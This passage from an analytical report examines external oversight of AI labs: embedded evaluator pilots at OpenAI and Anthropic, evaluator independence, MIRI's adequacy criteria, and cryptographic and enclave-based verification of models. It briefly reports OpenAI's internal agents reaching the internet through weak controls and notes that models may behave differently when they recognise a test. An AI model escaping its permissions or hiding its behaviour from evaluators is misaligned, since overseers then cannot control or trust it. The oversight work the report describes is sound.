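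These rules affect what Apollo hears and what it can publish. OpenAI would learn that an unlisted employee wanted to talk, and could later decline to confirm what that person said. Apollo would then need independent evidence, which would be hard to find without access to internal messages.

Some of these limits have reasonable grounds. Even employees don't see everything, since labs restrict sensitive projects to people who need to know. Slack messages contain personal matters, legal advice and trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI also found a hidden recording device in a conference room less than two months before it announced the pilots. But these concerns are a better reason to exclude certain channels, or to supervise evaluators' searches, than to exclude Slack altogether.

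OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Whether this access is enough depends on the question. For example, Transluce can learn a lot about the quality of a test from its transcripts, but not whether managers ignored a warning about it.

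### How the programmes measure up

GovAI's paper examines seven design questions that a lab and its evaluators have to settle for an embedded assessment: what to assess, how to gather information, how long the work lasts, when it takes place, on what terms, what to disclose publicly and where to escalate serious concerns.

GovAI recommends covering at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit them, and model alignment. OpenAI's four assessments concentrate on monitoring and alignment. They give less attention to security controls and permissions, although weak controls let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May. Anthropic's description of what embedded evaluators can do is broad enough to include all three areas, and METR's reports should show whether its access is as broad in practice.

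METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks stronger for gathering information because it is meant to resemble an employee's access, while OpenAI's evaluators have to request more of what they need. But Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's decisions, which will let outsiders judge the restrictions. If Anthropic's evaluators published a similar record, their findings would be easier to interpret.

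GovAI also thinks assessments should be continuous, because a short visit can easily miss a problem. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first note that agents are known to have left each other, on 12 May, and the company's alarm on 19 July. Suppose an evaluator's visit starts on a random day of the year. The chance that it overlaps with an episode of that length is

(length of visit + 68) ÷ 365.

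This is about 30 per cent for a six-week visit and about 52 per cent for a four-month one. Evaluators who can read old logs may also find earlier problems, and Transluce will see many transcripts from past runs. But some evidence, such as what staff believed at the time, is much harder to recover afterwards.

Apollo and METR will both examine training at OpenAI, which is an improvement on testing a model days before its release. But a pilot that covers one training run may miss the next, and labs change their methods quickly. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

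GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo's two reports would meet that pace throughout the pilot. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in about 13 months, or roughly one every 11 weeks. But a regular schedule does not guarantee useful detail, as the redactions in METR's November assessment showed.

OpenAI's escalation process is one of its programme's better features, at least for Transluce. An evaluator who finds an urgent danger can take it directly to a committee with the power to stop a release. But the committee may not act, and it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. An evaluator would be in a stronger position if it could also warn a regulator without the lab's permission.

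Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators design assessments around a developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify those claims, and publish the results. Apollo's pilot follows that design, and its four claims are specific enough for readers to notice if a final report fails to address one. Such an omission would be harder to notice with Anthropic's broader descriptions of its evaluators' work, although its risk reports do contain specific arguments for METR to examine.

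Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The dispute at OpenAI concerns access, but resources could become a problem too. Six people working for four months provide two person-years of work, which is not much for assessing a company's training, tests, internal use and monitoring. Nobody can judge how much influence the findings have until an evaluator reports something that would be expensive to fix.

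### Evaluators who depend on labs

An evaluator can depend on a lab for money, business or access. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the conflict of interest at Accenture. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and Accenture is already Anthropic's largest customer for Claude Code, a tool that writes software.

The fees may be a smaller problem than Accenture's other ties to AI. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that a leading model was dangerous could worry its clients. Its staff also rely on the product of the company they are assessing.

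Anthropic says that evaluators need to be independent, meaning they should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could fail a strict version of that test. METR and SecureBio make this less worrying, because an overly favorable report from Accenture might contradict theirs. But this helps only if the evaluators examine the same questions and publish enough for readers to compare their answers.

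Anthropic acknowledges that paying an evaluator directly is not ideal. It says the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither option exists yet. It also says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for the safety of its models. This candour is welcome, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Six wealthy companies have already signed the same accord, and they could set up a pooled fund fairly quickly if they wanted to.

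Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI, one that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping OpenAI debug its training may well make the models safer, but people who help build a system are poorly placed to judge it independently. Goodfire's findings should therefore count for less as an audit than METR's or Apollo's, even if OpenAI learns more from them.

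Nonprofits that refuse payment from a lab still need the lab to give them access. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen people who will see its secrets, but a lab could also use screening to exclude a persistent critic. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing how many people the lab rejected and the general reasons.

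The field is also small. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo before joining the company. Such moves help evaluators understand how labs work, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a lab may hesitate to embarrass it. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help.

Independence is also of limited use without good methods, because an honest evaluator with a weak test could falsely reassure the public just as a compromised one could. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the state of the science as well as about evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has similarly argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

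According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has proposed hosting groups such as Apollo instead. It may be right about the government's current abilities. But its dispute with Apollo shows the weakness of hosting, which is that the company being assessed decides how much the assessors see. A pooled fund would not change that, but an evaluator with a right to inspect could insist on seeing the rest.

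## Which adequacy criteria can be checked, and by whom

Even an evaluator with a legal right to inspect a lab could not answer every question about it. MIRI's criteria for operational adequacy illustrate the difficulties because they cover the whole organisation, not only its models. Yudkowsky drafted them in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI's staff tried for years to revise the draft to their satisfaction, then gave up and published it almost unchanged in May 2022.

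### The six dimensions

- **Trustworthy command:** the people who control the project's technology, in law and in practice, can be trusted with it. The technology includes any AI system already running.
- **Research closure:** the project can keep its discoveries within a trustworthy group and does not publish them by default.
- **Strong operational security:** spies and thieves cannot take the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
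- **Commitment to the common good:** leaders and staff are credibly committed to the welfare of people alive today and to a good long-term future.
- **Alignment mindset:** someone with technical control can devise new ways to make an AI pursue the intended goals, and everyone on the project expects this to be very hard and dangerous.
- **Requisite resources:** the project has enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors.

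The demands for secrecy and a long lead come from a scenario Yudkowsky expects. For at least a year, the leading project's AI could destroy the world if someone removed its safety measures, but could not yet safely stop others from building a dangerous AI. Anyone who stole the code during that period could cause the catastrophe. Readers who find this unlikely may want to relax those two demands, but they could still care who commands the project and how carefully its members think about safety.

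For most dimensions he describes several grades, from "token" through "improving" to "adequate" and sometimes "excellent". Security is token if it keeps strangers out of the building, and adequate if a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed. When two projects merge, the result gets the lower of their grades. By the same logic, an assessor who ignores a lab's partners and suppliers may grade it too highly.

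### What it would take to check them

Each dimension contains some questions that public evidence can answer, some that require access, and some that even access would not settle.

| Dimension | Question | Grade | Evidence or power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Who can appoint and remove directors? | Public | Charter and securities filings, where the law requires them |
| Command | Do directors see full test results before a release? | Access | An auditor with the board papers and the test results from the same day |
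| Command | Could technical staff shut the model down against the owners' wishes? | Access | A list of who holds which passwords and keys, and a drill |
| Command | Would directors hold out against staff and investors? | Not settled | Past conduct gives hints |
| Closure | Does the lab publish methods that make models more capable? | Public | Papers and released code |
| Closure | Who inside the lab can read its most sensitive research? | Access | An auditor with permission lists and access logs |
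| Closure | Do researchers trade ideas with friends at rival labs? | Not settled | Interviews help, but private conversations leave no record |
| Security | Do cloud companies offer the lab's model to customers? | Public | The cloud companies' catalogues |
| Security | Could a criminal gang copy the weights? | Access | A reviewer with permission to attack and a list of every copy |
| Security | Has a foreign state already copied them unnoticed? | Not settled | A forensic search and help from intelligence agencies |
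| Common good | Has the company bound itself to a public purpose? | Public | Its charter |
| Common good | Has it ever given up a profitable launch for safety reasons? | Access | An auditor with launch plans, minutes and private interviews |
| Common good | Would its leaders give up a decisive lead to protect the public? | Not settled | Nothing conclusive until they face the choice |
| Alignment mindset | Does the lab publish its argument that a model is safe? | Public | Risk reports |
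| Alignment mindset | Does anyone check that the argument's assumptions still hold? | Access | Monitoring data and records of what staff did when an assumption failed |
| Alignment mindset | Could its staff foresee a danger nobody has met before? | Not settled | Expert judgement, on which experts disagree |
| Resources | How much money does the lab have? | Public | Accounts, if its shares are listed |
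| Resources | How much computing power goes to safety research? | Access | Records of chip use, and interviews about what counts as safety |
| Resources | Is it a year ahead of less careful rivals? | Not settled | A right to inspect every rival, including foreign and secret projects |

The questions the public can check mostly concern what a lab has promised, published or spent. A lab could do well on all of them and still be careless. Answering two of the unsettled questions, on foreign theft and on rivals, would require a government's help because most of the evidence is outside the lab.

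The access available to outside evaluators can change quickly. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By October 2026, METR had staff working inside Anthropic.

Alignment mindset is hard to assess because the assessor may need to have it too. Yudkowsky argues that people with only ordinary caution may not recognise the deeper kind. He concluded in 2017 that a new project would essentially have to trust him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. That may have been his honest judgement, but it is useless as an auditing standard, since he could dismiss any auditor who disagreed with him as too shallow to see the problem. An auditor could much more easily check whether a project has met another of his demands, which is to write down the assumptions its safety depends on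 and monitor whether they are true.

### Records, conduct and dispositions

Some criteria are hard to check only because the evidence is in records that outsiders can't see. An auditor with access to the board papers could compare them with the test results in an afternoon.

Other criteria concern what people do all year, which a single visit can miss. Staff may follow the two-person rule for copying model weights on the day of the visit and ignore it in the week before a launch. Logs record past conduct, but an auditor who only samples them can still miss many violations. Suppose staff copied the weights 10,000 times in a year and 20 of those copies lacked a second approval. An auditor who checks 100 copies at random has only an 18 per cent chance of finding even one of the 20. Checking 1,000 raises the chance to 88 per cent. A program that compares every copy with the approvals would find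 all 20 if the log is complete.

Some conduct, such as whether managers listen to objections, leaves no log, so an observer has to be there to see it. Brundage and colleagues point out that US regulators already use embedded inspectors for nuclear power plants and the most important banks.

The hardest criteria to check concern what people would do in a situation that has not yet arisen. No document can establish whether directors would choose safety over a launch worth billions until they have faced that choice. Past choices are some evidence, but a company that once gave up $10 million for safety might not give up $10 billion.

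Binding commitments can replace a question about character with one about incentives, which an assessor can partly answer from documents. Suppose a lab promises to wait for an outside review before each release. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise when

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking the promise.

If skipping the review is worth $200 million to a lab and an auditor would catch the breach half the time, the penalty has to exceed $400 million to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that, although bad publicity might cost the lab more than the fine. A lab could also encrypt its weights and give an outside body one of the two keys needed to use them in a product. Assessors could then check who holds the key instead of guessing whether executives will keep their word.

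But the outside body may give in to the same pressure, and the lab may be able to change the arrangement. Yudkowsky gives only an "improving" grade to a contract that moves control of the technology from the board to researchers who understand alignment. For an adequate grade, every director must understand the danger. The board must also accept that technical leaders may keep a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tries to make the AI public. An inspector could test the erasure system, but could only ask the directors whether they would accept its use.

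### What an inspection can miss

Most auditors assume that the company is not trying to fool them. A dishonest lab could edit its logs, coach its staff or move a project to machines the auditor doesn't know about. For their highest AI Assurance Level, Brundage and colleagues propose inspections at short notice, several independently selected audit teams, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. They also propose that auditors destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

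By a very tentative estimate, either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level. Even the larger sum is small for a company that spends billions, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Under the same proposal, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion when a lab refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Auditors could start doing this now at almost no cost.

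An honest lab may also fail to tell an auditor a fact because neither realises that it matters. Brundage and colleagues describe a wider "completeness problem", which is the difficulty of being confident that nothing important is missing. That confidence is hard to reach when, for example, someone can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Auditors could look for hidden projects by accounting for all of a lab's computing power, but the accounts would have to be very accurate. The invented 50,000-chip lab in the earlier training compute example would perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If an auditor accounted for 95 per cent of these, the remaining 3.2 × 10^25 would be enough to train a model using about three times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

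Findings can also go out of date soon after the visit. Brundage and colleagues propose examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and automatically monitoring how running products behave. Each certificate would lapse if the conditions behind it changed materially, but there is no agreed threshold for a material change. If the threshold is too low, a lab that updates its products every week may rarely have a valid certificate, and if it is too high, a certificate may describe a system that no longer exists.

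Safety culture, or how staff usually treat risks when nobody is checking, is especially hard to inspect. Interviews can provide clues, such as repeated accounts of one team cutting corners. But most employees know what a good answer sounds like, and those who fear for their jobs may say little. People who have only worked at careless companies may think their habits are normal.

An auditor might learn more by picking ten old warnings from the lab's internal reporting system and tracing what happened to each. The auditor could check how long managers took to respond and whether the person who raised the problem was promoted or left within the year. This would still miss warnings that people were afraid to write down.

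Models create a further problem, because one that recognises a test may not show its ordinary behaviour.

### Proving a test score without revealing the model

The more an auditor sees, the more the lab has to fear from a leak. Cryptographers have a partial remedy in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe how a lab could use one to prove a secret model's test score:

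1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The lab turns the model's architecture, which the auditor knows, and the scoring rule into a fixed set of equations.
2. The lab sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the weights. This works like a fingerprint that hides the weights but prevents the lab from swapping them for others later.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the lab.
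4. The lab runs the model on the texts and returns the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts or rejects the claim.

Because the lab commits to the weights before it sees the test, it cannot train the model to do well on those particular texts.

The auditor can check the proof without repeating the lab's calculation. Running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. In a procedure called sumcheck, the auditor sends the lab a random number in each round, and the lab replies with a short formula that must agree with its previous answer. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A lab that began with a false total would almost certainly contradict itself, because it cannot predict the random numbers. For functions that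 are hard to write as sums, the lab proves that its values appear in a public table of correct answers.

A valid proof establishes that the committed weights got the stated score on those texts. It does not establish how the lab trained the model, whether customers get the same model, or whether the lab has a more dangerous one elsewhere. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the proof as a broader guarantee of safety or origin. The proof covers a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. Because the lab sees the test texts, the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

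Liang and colleagues estimate that, on a single graphics chip (GPU), a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds for a 512-token text, and the auditor could check it in less than half a second. They reached these estimates by timing the main parts of the calculation on artificial data and adding up the results, and have not yet proved a real model's score from start to finish. Computing the commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need 34 to 39 hours, which would be tolerable for an annual audit. Testing an agent that works for hours with many tools would require much longer proofs.

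Other systems already prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one vendor's report of proofs at 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model. Several academic systems reach only one to three tokens per second on far smaller models, though differences in hardware and security make the speeds hard to compare.

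Proving how a lab trained a model is much harder. Xia and colleagues measured a system for proving fine-tuning (adapting an existing model). Proving one step on a 7-billion-parameter model took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. An earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove one step of full training for a network of only 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years.

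Proof software may also prove less than its users think. Xia and colleagues found that a reworked version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a particular model produced an output, still accepted proofs after someone altered the model's weights, because the code did not tie the proof to the weights. An auditor who relied on such software without examining it could certify the wrong model.

### Hardware that attests which program ran

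Secure hardware is usually much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that other software on the machine, including the operating system, is not supposed to read or alter. When a program loads, the chip fingerprints it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature to find out which program is running, a process called remote attestation.

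*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to let a lab and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together. The lab submits its encrypted weights, and the auditor submits its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with signed fingerprints of the model and the test. Since the lab never sees the questions, the auditor can reuse them.

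The enclave can later attach a signed statement to each answer a customer receives, showing that the answer came from the tested model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the gap this addresses, which is that a proof that a program is safe does not show whether the system people are using runs that program.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave could not use a GPU, so it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU.

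Newer hardware removes much of this performance penalty. In *PAL*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues combined an Intel processor with NVIDIA's H100 GPU to attest fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions, with less than 11 per cent overhead for common operations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still calls it impractical to fine-tune or run a large model entirely inside an enclave, because memory and speed are limited.

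That objection is strongest for older chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unprotected, a serious gap for a model that runs across many GPUs. NVIDIA's later Blackwell systems encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that by January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested confidential evaluations in H100 enclaves, but only on small systems that were not in production.

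A more basic weakness for audits is that the lab may own the machine. A dishonest lab could then open the case and tamper with the chips for months, whereas a cloud customer mostly worries about snooping software. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude from their analysis physical attacks such as swapping a GPU or tapping the connections to memory. An auditor could insist on a data centre that neither side controls, but the lab would then have to send its weights there.

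Attackers may not need physical access to the chip. *FAARM* (2025) describes an attack called MOLE, in which someone who controls a Mali GPU's driver loads malicious firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The attacker can then steal protected data or quietly change an AI's output. Mali chips are common in phones, so the attack does not show that NVIDIA's data centre chips are vulnerable. It succeeded because the security design relied on the firmware without checking it, so an auditor should ask whether other designs do the same.

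Neither proofs nor enclaves can show whether a program does what people want. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) calls this the "semantic gap" and proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave, where it could examine confidential material without showing it to a human. A small model can do this within the enclave, but for harder questions the auditor would have to send some of the information to a more capable model outside. If the audited company is a frontier lab, that model might belong to a competitor or to the lab itself. The AI auditor could also misjudge what it reads, even if the hardware proves which auditor was running.

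These methods are most promising for rules that a machine can enforce. A lab could keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to a program that requires two approvals. Attestation would let an auditor confirm that this program was running without relying on the lab's word. To be sure that nobody could get around the rule, the auditor would still have to search the lab's other machines for unencrypted copies of the weights.
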